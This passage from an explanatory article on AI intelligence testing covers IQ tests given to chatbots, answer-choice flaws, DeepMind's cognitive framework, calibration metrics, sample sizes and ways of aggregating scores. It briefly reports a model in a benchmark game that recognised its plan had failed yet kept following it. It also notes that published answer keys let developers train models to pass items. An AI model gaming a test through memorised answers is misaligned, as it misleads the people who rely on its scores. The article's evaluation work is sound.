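A solver can find the answer without looking at the grid. Six of the eight choices contain three shapes, six are grey and five are squares, so combining the most common value of each attribute gives the correct answer, three grey squares. Sheng Hu and colleagues confirmed the flaw by training neural networks on the answer choices alone. The networks picked the right answer far more often than the one time in eight expected from guessing.

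Hu and colleagues corrected RAVEN in a version called I-RAVEN, which builds the answer choices in stages. The software starts with the right answer and adds a copy with one attribute changed, such as three black squares. It then copies both with a second attribute changed, and copies all four with a third changed. In the example, the eight choices would be split evenly between grey and black, between three shapes and two, and between squares and circles. Counting attributes now gives a tie, and the accuracy of networks that saw only the choices fell to about chance. RAVEN-FAIR, by Yaniv Benny and colleagues, makes each wrong answer by altering either the right answer or an earlier wrong one, so the right answer is no longer the one that all the others resemble.

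The original flaw would hardly matter in a test for people, because they see the grid and have no reason to ignore it. But a network trained on tens of thousands of examples will pick up any regularity that predicts the answer.

### Published IQ scores

Most IQs that people quote for AI models come from a free online matrix test from Mensa Norway, a society for people with high IQs. The *IQ Test* has 35 puzzles, a 25-minute limit and a scale from 85 to 145. Mensa Norway warns that the test is not a substitute for a professional one.

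In March 2024 the journalist Maxim Lott gave the test to several chatbots, describing each puzzle in words as if to a blind person. GPT-4 averaged 13 correct answers, for an IQ of 85, according to *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024). The descriptions may have helped the chatbots, because someone who writes "three grey squares" has already picked out the number, the shade and the shape. Sanghi and Dowe had avoided picture questions partly because they feared doing too much of the program's work.

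The lowest IQ the test gives is 85, so Lott extended the scale downwards by subtracting three points for each further wrong answer. Each puzzle has six choices, so a model that guesses at random gets about six right, which gives it an IQ of about 64 under this rule.

Lott's website, TrackingAI, later added a private test whose questions are not online. OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the Mensa Norway test in April 2025 but only 116 on the private one, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. About 1 in 120 people score at least 136, and about 1 in 7 score at least 116. The gap was smaller for Grok-4 Expert Mode, which scored 136 on the Mensa test and 126 on the private one, according to AIgazine's *Grok4 Expert Mode scores 136 on AI IQ tests beating top rivals*. Memorised answers would explain both gaps, but the private test may also be harder or its conversion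 to IQ less generous. Only results from a group of people who took both tests could show which explanation is right.

Leading AI models now score near the top of the public test's range. Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* (2025) gives GPT-5.2 Pro a Mensa Norway IQ of 147, above the test's maximum. By May 2026, Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and GPT-5.4 Pro were tied at 145 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 141, according to VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026). Each puzzle is worth roughly three points, so the four-point gap may be a difference of one or two puzzles.

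AI IQ, the website in that headline, bases its scores on AI benchmarks rather than an IQ test. Its creator, the engineer Ryan Shea, takes 12 benchmarks in abstract reasoning, mathematics, programming and academic knowledge, converts each result to an IQ with a curve he calibrated by hand, and averages the four areas. GPT-5.5 scored highest in May 2026, at about 136. With different curves, the same results could have given 120 or 150, and no norm group exists to show which is right. VentureBeat defends the site as easier for buyers to use than dozens of separate benchmark tables, which is a reasonable argument for ranking the models, though a ranking doesn't need the IQ scale.

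Another approach converts the rarity of an achievement into an IQ score. *What AI scores while we can still keep score* (2026) estimates that about 1 American in 8 million achieves a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and converts this to a "Math IQ" of 177. Two AI systems achieved perfect scores in July 2026. The arithmetic is correct for a bell curve, but most teenagers never enter these competitions, so the figure partly reflects who enters.

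These methods can give very different results for the same model. GPT-4 Turbo had an IQ of about 75 on Shea's site, while its Wechsler index scores ranged from 50 to 150.

### Whether machines should take human tests

In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to let his colleagues test Watson, the IBM computer that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, with a specially designed set of intelligence tests. He argued that only a computer that passed without its programmers knowing the test types in advance could count as truly intelligent. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied that the 960-line program had already done something close to this, since it passed tests it had not seen before.

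If psychologists chose questions that the program would fail, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue, the test would be like a CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots. Reading distorted letters was easy for people and hard for computers, but nobody thought it was a sign of intelligence. A test chosen because current machines fail it would have the same defect, and its designers would have to replace it whenever machines improved.

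They also argue that there is no average machine. A programmer can build a system that fails the easy questions and passes the hard ones, so the difficulty that psychologists measured in people may not apply to machines. Completing a number series depends heavily on *g* in people, yet a short program can do it. They wanted universal tests for people, animals and machines, with difficulty derived from mathematics. But Hernández-Orallo had already helped design a test on similar principles, and the same small program slightly outscored people on it.

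Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that an IQ test will produce a score for a language model whether or not the model has the human trait that the score is supposed to measure. They want researchers to stop using human tests on AI systems and develop new ones for traits on which these systems differ. Before comparing people with models, researchers would have to establish measurement invariance, meaning that the test measures the same thing in the same way in both.

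Sühr and colleagues' best evidence comes from personality questionnaires. A model that gives the same answer to every question can look like an average person, because half of the questions are scored in reverse. This problem is less damaging for intelligence tests, whose questions have right answers. A model that answers 30 unfamiliar matrix problems correctly has solved them, however it did so. But it is doubtful whether those answers show that the model has the wide range of other abilities that a person with the same score would probably have. Sühr and colleagues give the example of AI systems whose success on the bar exam encourages lawyers to trust them. A US judge recently penalised three lawyers for citing cases that an AI had made up.

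Some researchers defend using human tests. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, Bringsjord and Schimanski even define AI as building systems that score well on them. They expect readers to find this definition absurdly narrow, and they respond that some intelligence tests are richer than people think. Their response answers the objection that the tests are only puzzles better than it answers the objection about norms.

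The more practical defence is that people are the only reference point available. Even Sühr and colleagues concede that nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be. Without human results, a tester cannot tell whether 80% on a pattern test is an excellent score or a poor one. This is a good reason to give people and machines the same questions, but it does not justify the IQ scale. A report can state that the model solved 28 of 35 puzzles and the median adult solved 19, without implying anything about the model's other abilities.

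### Checks before reporting an IQ

A tester who still wants to report an IQ for an AI system can avoid the worst mistakes with a few inexpensive checks.

1. Find out who the norm group was, including its age and size. If no people took the questions under similar conditions, the result is not an IQ.
2. Use new or private questions alongside the public ones and publish both scores. For o3 this would mean reporting 136 and 116 together.
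3. Hide the questions and show the system only the answer choices. With eight choices it should get about one in eight right, and a much higher score means that the choices give the answer away.
4. Put a random guesser through the same scoring. Lott's extended scale would fail this check below about 70.
5. Change the order of the choices and the wording of the instructions, then run the test again. If the score moves by ten points, so should the margin of error.
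6. Record every departure from the manual, such as describing pictures in words, allowing extra time or reporting the best of several attempts. Each one weakens the comparison with people who followed the rules.
7. Treat the top of the scale as a limit. A perfect result on the Mensa Norway test is "145 or above", and 147 is not a possible score.
8. Publish the subtest scores, and leave out the total if a required part is missing or if the gaps between parts would be very rare in people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have failed on both counts.

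## Dividing abilities into subdomains and writing test cases

A test builder who does not borrow a human test has to write a new one. No single question can test memory or reasoning as a whole, so the builder divides each broad ability into narrower ones, chooses a task for each, and writes the items (the individual questions or puzzles) that make up the task. Mistakes at any of these steps affect the final score and are hard to detect from it.

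### DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* divides general intelligence into ten faculties. The list draws on laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, so it includes basic abilities that CHC theory barely covers, such as detecting the edge of an object.

| Faculty | What it covers | One of its narrower abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text | Counting the objects in a scene |
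| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | Controlling a mouse and keyboard |
| Attention | Concentrating on what matters for a goal | Ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Learning by watching others |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information | Remembering to do something later |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Finding the best explanation for a set of facts |
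| Metacognition | Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | Estimating whether an answer is right |
| Executive functions | Directing behaviour towards goals | Planning a sequence of actions |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in a particular field | Working out cause and effect |
| Social cognition | Interpreting and responding to people | Negotiating |

The researchers treat the first eight abilities as building blocks. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that each use several of the others at once. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten to fail at some real tasks that most people can do, but they present this as a hypothesis that still needs evidence.

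Some boundaries between abilities are a matter of convention. This scheme puts working memory, which people use to hold intermediate results while doing a sum, under executive functions, whereas CHC theory treats short-term memory as a separate broad ability. A model that loses track halfway through a calculation could therefore appear to have a planning problem on one test and a memory problem on another.

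### From metacognition to a single question

One branch of the framework leads from metacognition to confidence calibration, the ability to estimate how likely an answer is to be right. A doctor who uses an AI system needs to know when to distrust it, and the system's own confidence is only useful if it is accurate. Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, wrote a set of tests in this area and published them on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. With one of them, the branch continues down to a single question:

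| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Faculty | Metacognition |
| Ability | Monitoring one's own thinking |
| Sub-ability | Confidence calibration |
| Task | Answer 24 questions and rate confidence in each answer from 1 to 10 |
| Item | How many stations does the New York City subway have? |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the correct answer, 472, with a confidence of 10. One answer is almost no evidence of calibration, though. A system is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

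The Brier score is a common scoring rule. For each answer, the tester writes the stated confidence as a number between 0 and 1, subtracts 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong, and squares the result. An answer with 80% confidence scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong. The Brier score is the average over all items, and lower is better.

Oliveira's subway task uses a different rule. It calculates the correlation *r* between confidence and correctness and converts it to a score out of 100 with the formula (*r* + 1) ÷ 2 × 100. Four invented models, each with 7 right answers out of 10, show how far the two rules can disagree:

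| Model | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Brier score | Correlation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0.21 | about 50 |
| B | 100% | 100% | 0.30 | about 50 |
| C | 95% | 30% | 0.03 | 100 |
| D | 20% | 10% | 0.45 | 100 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Model D's confidence is far too low and its Brier score is the worst, yet it gets the maximum correlation score because its confidence is always slightly higher when it is right. The correlation therefore measures how well a model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, which is useful but is not calibration. Oliveira acknowledges the difference, although the task is still named "Confidence Calibration".

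Another of Oliveira's tasks has 12 factual questions, and the model rates its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The task uses the Brier score, then deducts up to 20 points if the confidence ratings hardly vary and up to 10 more if their range is narrow. The deductions are meant to catch models that always report certainty, but a model that answered all 12 questions correctly with a confidence of 100 would also lose 30 points.

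Of eight models, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score on the correlation task (88) and the worst on the 12 questions (41). Oliveira interprets the gap as a weakness that an overall calibration score would hide, but differences in the tasks' questions, confidence scales and scoring rules could also have contributed. The raw answers are better evidence, because Flash gave a confidence of 100 for eleven answers and 95 for the other, but got 8 of the 12 right. If a company had people check only answers with a confidence below 80, they would see none of Flash's four mistakes.

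A tester can also infer confidence from what a model does. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* suggests letting the model bet on its answers or abstain. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three, and abstaining scores zero. To maximise its expected score, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure, and the tester can find its confidence by changing the stakes. This assumes that the model tries to maximise its expected score and is indifferent to risk. If it avoids risk, it will appear less confident than it is.

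### DeepMind's evaluation protocol

DeepMind's researchers set five requirements for the tasks:

1. Each task should isolate a specific ability, so that a low score identifies the weakness.
2. The items should be held out.
3. An independent third party should check both the tasks and the results.
4. The items should range from easy to very hard for people, and include some that people find easy and AI systems find hard.
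5. Each faculty should have several tasks in different formats, such as multiple choice, open answers and problems with many steps.

The subway question fails the second requirement. Its answer is easy to find, and Oliveira has released the items and answer keys, so a developer could train a model to answer "472" with a confidence of 10.

The protocol then requires a baseline from a large sample of people, who get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. DeepMind proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because many real situations require knowledge that people acquire through education and adult life. For specialist work, this is a lower standard than the one in DeepMind's own *Levels of AGI*, which compares AI systems with skilled adults.

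The results form a cognitive profile with a separate percentile for each faculty. According to DeepMind, a system below the median in any faculty has a significant weakness, one above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

Few people would score above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would. Human abilities do correlate, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only about 1 person in 11 would meet this standard. So a system could fail it and still be more capable than most people.

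Percentiles can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose nearly everyone scores between 96% and 100% on an object recognition test. A system that scored 94% would be close to the bottom of the human range, although it would make only a few more mistakes than a typical person. Publishing the percentage correct next to the percentile would prevent this misunderstanding.

### The Kaggle hackathon

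DeepMind's researchers found useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks were also fully public, which created a risk of contamination. In March 2026 DeepMind and Kaggle therefore launched a competition to write new ones. According to the post announcing *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the competition covered the four faculties with large gaps, plus executive functions. The prize fund was $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every track and $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall. Entries closed on 16 April.

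Kaggle's software lets users write checks on a model's answer, group checks into a task, and combine tasks into a benchmark. In *Agentic Evaluations at Scale*, Kang and Aaron (2026), who both work at Kaggle, argue for opening this work to people outside AI laboratories. They cite a wastewater engineer in Turkey with 20 years of experience, who wrote a benchmark after fatal accidents in which people had not followed safety procedures. They also found that judging originality still requires human experts, and that getting those experts to agree takes work.

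Turn Bench, a winner in the executive functions track, consists of simple games whose rules or goals often change partway through. In one set, the player can gather resources directly or spend several turns building a farm that produces them. In one of these games, Anthropic's Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It called this a critical mistake, but wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building. A score alone would not show that the model identified the problem but did not change its plan.

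Turn Bench has little human data. Five people tried the games and found them trivial, whereas DeepMind's protocol calls for a large representative sample. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* also concedes that the games do not closely match real work and that the results may not hold when the prompts change.

Another entry, described in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), tests planning with staff rotas. A conventional program calculates the best possible rota, so a model's attempt can be scored from 0 to 100 instead of pass or fail. The rotas have between 105 and 3,360 slots to fill, and software can generate new ones whenever the old ones leak. The average score across all models was 81.5 on small rotas, 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 100 to 53.8.

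The results came out on 1 June. One of the $25,000 prizes went to GAUGE, a benchmark of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, according to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. The article is mainly about a different winner, which commenters on the forum Hacker News said was obviously AI-generated. They may be right, but a benchmark written by AI can still be good. Its value depends on whether its items meet the five requirements, which the article does not examine.

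In November DeepMind followed up with Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 simple prompts that Kelly (2026) announced in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the exam tests whether models answer everyday questions correctly every time, and that a new $50,000 hackathon invites people to find more tasks that leading models get wrong. A model that answers each prompt correctly 98% of the time would be right five times in a row on about 90% of prompts, so it would make at least one mistake on about 52 of the 544.

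### Rating existing items by what they demand

Writing new items is expensive, and researchers already have thousands of old ones. Zhou, Pacchiardi, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2025) developed a way to reuse them in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates every item on 18 scales, including attention, logical reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. José Hernández-Orallo, a co-author, had argued in 2012 that what is difficult for people may not be difficult for machines.

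Each scale starts at 0, for items that don't require the ability, and has an open top level of 5+. A written guide describes what an item at each level requires, and a language model, GPT-4o, uses it to rate each item. For example, the question "A train leaves at 14:10 and takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?" might get a 2 for quantitative reasoning, a 1 for attention and a 0 for knowledge of biology. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) notes that the first version covers 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, for a total of 289,944 ratings.

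Researchers can use the ratings to describe a model's abilities on the same scales. If a model succeeds on 95% of items at level 2 for attention, 75% at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 15% at level 5, its attention score is 4, the level at which it succeeds half the time. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, also puts people and items on one scale, but it estimates an item's difficulty from who got it right. ADeLe's ratings come from the text of the item, so they do not change when better models appear.

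The ratings also show what a benchmark actually tests. Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* describes a benchmark based on civil service exams. Its designers meant it to test logical reasoning, but it also requires specialist knowledge and metacognition. TimeQA, a test of reasoning about time, has only medium-difficulty items, so it cannot distinguish between two weak models or two strong ones.

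Zhou and colleagues train a separate program, called an assessor, on the ratings and on a model's past successes and failures. The assessor can estimate the model's chance of success on new items, including items from unfamiliar benchmarks. Microsoft, whose researchers helped develop the method, reports about 88% prediction accuracy for GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

That figure is hard to judge on its own, because if a model gets 80% of the items right, someone who always predicts success will be right 80% of the time without using any ratings. A fairer test would compare several methods on the same hidden results. Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which closed on 30 November 2026, asked participants to predict whether AI systems had answered items correctly, and used the Brier score to compare their predictions.

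Test builders who use ADeLe still need new items. The original ones are public, so contamination remains a risk, and all 16,108 are text, so they cannot test whether a system can interpret a photograph or a tone of voice. An AI rater may also miss a trap in a question and so give a low rating to items that other models get wrong. Even so, builders can use the ratings to find gaps cheaply before paying anyone to fill them.

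### Faults in the items

Many faults come from items that need several abilities at once. The large staff rotas are meant to test planning, but a model also has to write out thousands of entries without losing its place. A control task, such as copying a finished rota with 3,360 slots, would help to separate the two. If the model cannot do that, its low score is not good evidence of poor planning. Tools cause a similar problem. A model that looks up the date of a battle online shows that it can search, but DeepMind's researchers point out that its answer no longer measures its memory.

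Uneven coverage is harder to notice because every item may be sound. DeepMind's taxonomy lists roughly 100 abilities at its finest level, including nearly 30 for perception but only 5 for attention. A test that averaged 20 items for each ability would give perception almost six times the weight of attention. DeepMind avoids this by reporting each faculty separately, but the same problem can occur within a faculty. For example, a memory score based mostly on facts barely measures whether a system remembers what happened yesterday.

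Test builders can also mistake the effect of a format for a difference in ability. Suppose a model loses 10 points whenever it has to answer in a strict layout, and all the attention items use that layout while the reasoning items do not. The model will seem to have poor attention. If the builder tests both abilities in both formats, the 10-point loss will appear in the strict-layout items for each ability, making it clear that the format is the cause.

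Marking rules can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. One of Oliveira's questions is who won the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics. Gemini 2.5 Flash named all three winners, but the scoring software marked its answer wrong because it had written "Robert B. Laughlin" and the answer key had no middle initial. Kang and Aaron's simple example, a riddle about what gets wetter as it dries, shows the opposite risk. Their check passes any answer containing "towel", so it would also pass "not a towel, a sponge". Reading a sample of the marked answers would catch most such errors.

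### How many items a subdomain needs

Even with perfect items, a short test gives an imprecise score because a different selection would have given a different result. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference. If a system gets a proportion *p* of *n* independent items right, it is:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The standard error for a score of 70% on 25 items is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 25) = 0.092, or 9.2 percentage points. On 400 items it is 2.3 points. Reducing the error to a quarter requires sixteen times as many items.

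| Items | Score | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70% | 9.2 points | 52% to 88% |
| 100 | 70% | 4.6 points | 61% to 79% |
| 400 | 70% | 2.3 points | 66% to 74% |

Comparing two systems is harder still. If each takes a different set of 25 items and scores around 70%, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 13 points, so even a 20-point lead could easily be luck. Giving both systems the same items usually reduces this error, because neither can get an easier set.

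Oliveira's tasks have 10 to 24 items each. In Oliveira's reliability check, the rank correlation between confidence and correctness for Gemini 2.5 Flash's 24 answers on the subway task was 0.55. The 95% range was 0.14 to 0.80, so the model's confidence could be almost useless or very informative. On the 12-question task, one wrongly marked answer with a confidence of 100 adds 1/12 (about 0.08) to the average Brier score.

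Asking the same 25 questions ten times shows how much a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, but the test still covers only 25 questions. Related questions cause a milder version of this problem. Suppose a reading test has 400 questions, ten on each of 40 passages, and results on questions about the same passage have a correlation of 0.3. The test is then only as precise as one with about 108 independent questions, and the standard error rises from 2.3 to 4.4 points.

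Percentile profiles need enough test items for people as well as for the system, because a short human test can make an exceptional system look more ordinary than it is. Suppose people's true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a system scores 20 points above the median, at about the 98th percentile. If each person answers only 25 items, chance adds to the spread of their scores, and the same system appears at about the 93rd percentile.

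Games can require far more data because luck affects every round. Kaggle needed about 400,000 hands of poker to find statistically significant differences between models, according to Kang and Aaron.

These numbers limit how finely a builder can divide abilities. Testing each of DeepMind's roughly 100 narrow abilities with 400 items would take about 40,000 items, all private, independently checked and tried on people. A builder with only 2,500 items has 25 for each narrow ability but 250 for each faculty, so a faculty score of 70% has a standard error of 2.9 points. The ten faculty scores are then worth publishing, but the narrow scores are better used as hints about what to test next.

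## Combining task results into a score for breadth

Separate scores for ten abilities are useful to a careful reader, but most people who compare AI systems want a single number. To produce one, test builders must decide how much each ability counts and whether a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. The method matters because two standard ways of averaging the same ten scores for GPT-5 give 57% and 0%.

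### The ten-domain AGI score

The 57% comes from *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, including Gary Marcus, published in October 2025. They define AGI as an AI with at least the cognitive range and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and a score of 100% means that a system has reached that standard. Physical skills do not count, and neither does know-how that matters mainly for its economic value. Each of the ten CHC-based domains is worth 10 points:

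| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
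| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These are 2025 results, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models, so 57% is a poor guide to what AI can do now.

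The score has no fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks, give examples, and leave the grading to a person, who can also use the best benchmarks available at the time. General knowledge has five parts worth 2 points each, with sample questions ranging from what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete to the net force on a 2 kg object moving at a constant 3 metres per second (zero). The lack of fixed questions makes the score hard to game, because a grader can always write new ones, but also hard to reproduce. If one grader gave one point more than another on each part of general knowledge, their totals would differ by 5 points.

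With equal weights, an ability's share of the score depends on how many domains it is divided into. Three of the ten domains cover memory, so memory makes up 30% of the score. If long-term memory storage and retrieval were a single domain, GPT-5 would score 2 out of 10 on it and 61% across the nine domains.

### Averages that punish weakness

An ordinary average is *compensatory*, meaning that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. GPT-5's full marks in mathematics offset its zero for storing new memories. But to an employer, an accountant's skill at calculus would not make up for forgetting each day's work overnight.

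The generalised mean is a family of averages that lets a test builder choose how much compensation to allow. For *n* scores *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it is:

generalised mean = ((*x*₁^*p* + *x*₂^*p* + … + *x*ₙ^*p*) ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* controls how much high scores can compensate for low ones. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. At *p* = 0.5 it averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result, which lowers the result for uneven profiles. A system with 100% in mathematics and 0% in memory gets 50% at *p* = 1 but only 25% at *p* = 0.5, while a system with 50% in both gets 50% either way. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, where the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores, replaces it. A single zero then makes the result zero. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

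For GPT-5, the square roots of the ten domain scores (0.9, 1, 1, 0.7 and so on) add up to 7.005. Their average is 0.7005, and squaring that gives 49%.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 27% | 57% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 15% | 49% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes averaging the generalised mean of the domain scores over every exponent from −1 to 1, so that no single exponent has to be justified. On this measure GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. A system with the same score in every domain would get that score overall, because its generalised mean is the same at every exponent.

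Part of the 24% is an artefact. To keep the formula from collapsing, Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny constant, one millionth. That alone lifts GPT-5's geometric mean from 0% to 16%, and a constant of one billionth would have given about 8%. With a true zero, the average over exponents is about 22%. (Fourati also starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published table, which makes a small difference.)

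The argument for penalizing a system for weak abilities is that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs long-term memory, so a system's weakest ability may limit everything else it does. As Fourati points out, Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge such bottlenecks, but their total score does not account for them.

Some of Fourati's evidence is weaker than the argument. Correlations between people's scores on different mental tests do not show that poor memory will harm a machine's mathematics. Fourati also notes that GPT-5's coherence score of 24% is close to the 10% and 18% that two versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a different reasoning benchmark. But the scales are unrelated, since harder puzzles would have lowered the benchmark scores without lowering the coherence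 scores.

Strict rules also magnify small errors. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for memory storage instead of 0%, its geometric mean would have been 39% instead of 0%, and no test of ordinary length can reliably distinguish 1% from 0%. Merging storage and retrieval into one domain has an even larger effect. The merged domain scores 20%, and the geometric mean becomes 54%. So anyone who uses a strict rule has to justify the list of domains much more carefully than someone who uses a plain average. Even with a strict rule, strengths still make up for weaknesses within each domain.

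Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% on memory storage. Its ordinary average is only 3 points higher, at 60%, but its average over exponents more than doubles, to about 54%. Fourati calls this a fair reward for removing a bottleneck. The reward would be fair if better storage let the system use its other abilities on longer jobs, but the ten scores are not enough to tell whether it does.

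Counting the domains in which a system reaches a set standard is closer to the everyday meaning of breadth. GPT-5 reaches 90% in three domains, 50% in five and 40% in eight. The count is easy to understand but depends largely on the standard chosen. Publishing the lowest domain score next to the ordinary average is simpler and avoids most of these problems. GPT-5's result would be "57%, lowest domain 0%".

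### Whether success depends on difficulty

All of these rules need a list of domains. José Hernández-Orallo, who helped develop the ADeLe scales, and several colleagues devised a generality metric that needs a measure of difficulty instead. By their definition, a fully general system solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it, while a specialist solves some hard problems but fails easy ones outside its speciality.

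Here are four invented systems, each of which took ten items at each of five levels and got 30 of the 50 right:

| Pattern of success | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp limit | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradual decline | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Same at every level | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Only the hard items | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −1 |

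To calculate generality, first add up the success rates at the five levels. The sum is the system's *capability*, *C*, and here it is 3 for all four systems. Next, multiply each success rate by the midpoint of its level (0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 or 4.5) and add up the products to get *M*. Then:

generality = 1 − (2*M* − *C*²) ÷ (*C* × (5 − *C*))

For the system with a gradual decline, *M* is 0.5 + 1.2 + 1.5 + 1.4 + 0.9 = 5.5, so its generality is 1 − (11 − 9) ÷ (3 × 2) = 0.67.

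Unlike *g*, this number describes one system and can be calculated without a population. It is also separate from capability. A system that solves every level 1 item and nothing else has perfect generality despite its low capability, so any report of the metric should give both numbers. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied it to letter-series puzzles, two programs that looked only for arithmetic patterns had high capability but less generality than most of the people tested. The programs solved some difficult series but failed simpler ones that followed other kinds of pattern, which an average score would not have shown.

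The metric relies entirely on the difficulty ratings. If a tester rated the items by how hard people find them, a machine with its own consistent order of difficulty would look like a specialist. The metric also cannot detect gaps in abilities that the items do not test, so a system that only does mathematics could get a perfect generality score on a mathematics test.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

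Item response theory does not require difficulty ratings in advance. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes it as a family of mathematical models, and a common one is:

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is 50%. With *a* = 1, a system of ability 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance on an item of difficulty 3. With *a* = 3, the chances are 95% and less than 1%, so items with *a* = 3 separate strong systems from weak ones much more clearly.

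Software estimates all of these numbers from the observed answers. It starts with guesses, calculates how probable the answers would be if the guesses were true, and adjusts all the guesses until that probability is as high as possible. A system that gets half of a hard set right then receives a higher ability estimate than one that gets half of an easy set right.

The method assumes that a stronger system is more likely to answer each item correctly. The generality metric tests something close to that assumption. The method would still give a specialist system an ability estimate, but the estimate would predict that system's answers badly.

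### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Developers rarely test a new model on the benchmarks of three years ago, and old models score near zero on the new ones. A plain average across benchmarks would therefore compare models that took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by applying the logic of item response theory to whole benchmarks. Their work is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI maintains. The formula is nearly the same:

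expected benchmark score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is now the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the slope of the curve. A small invented example shows how the formula connects models that have no test in common:

| | School quiz | Research quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | not tested | 50% |

If both slopes are 1 and the school quiz has a difficulty of 0, Model A's score of 50% gives it a capability of 0, and Model B's 88% gives it a capability of 2. B scored 27% on the research quiz, which the formula gives for a model one unit below the quiz's difficulty, so that difficulty is 3. Model C scored 50% on the same quiz, so its capability is also 3. C is therefore three units above A, and we can compare them only because B took both quizzes.

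This makes the scale vulnerable to contamination. If B had seen some of the school quiz in training and would otherwise have scored 73%, correcting its score would put B at 1, the research quiz at 2, and C only two units above A, even though A's and C's results would not have changed.

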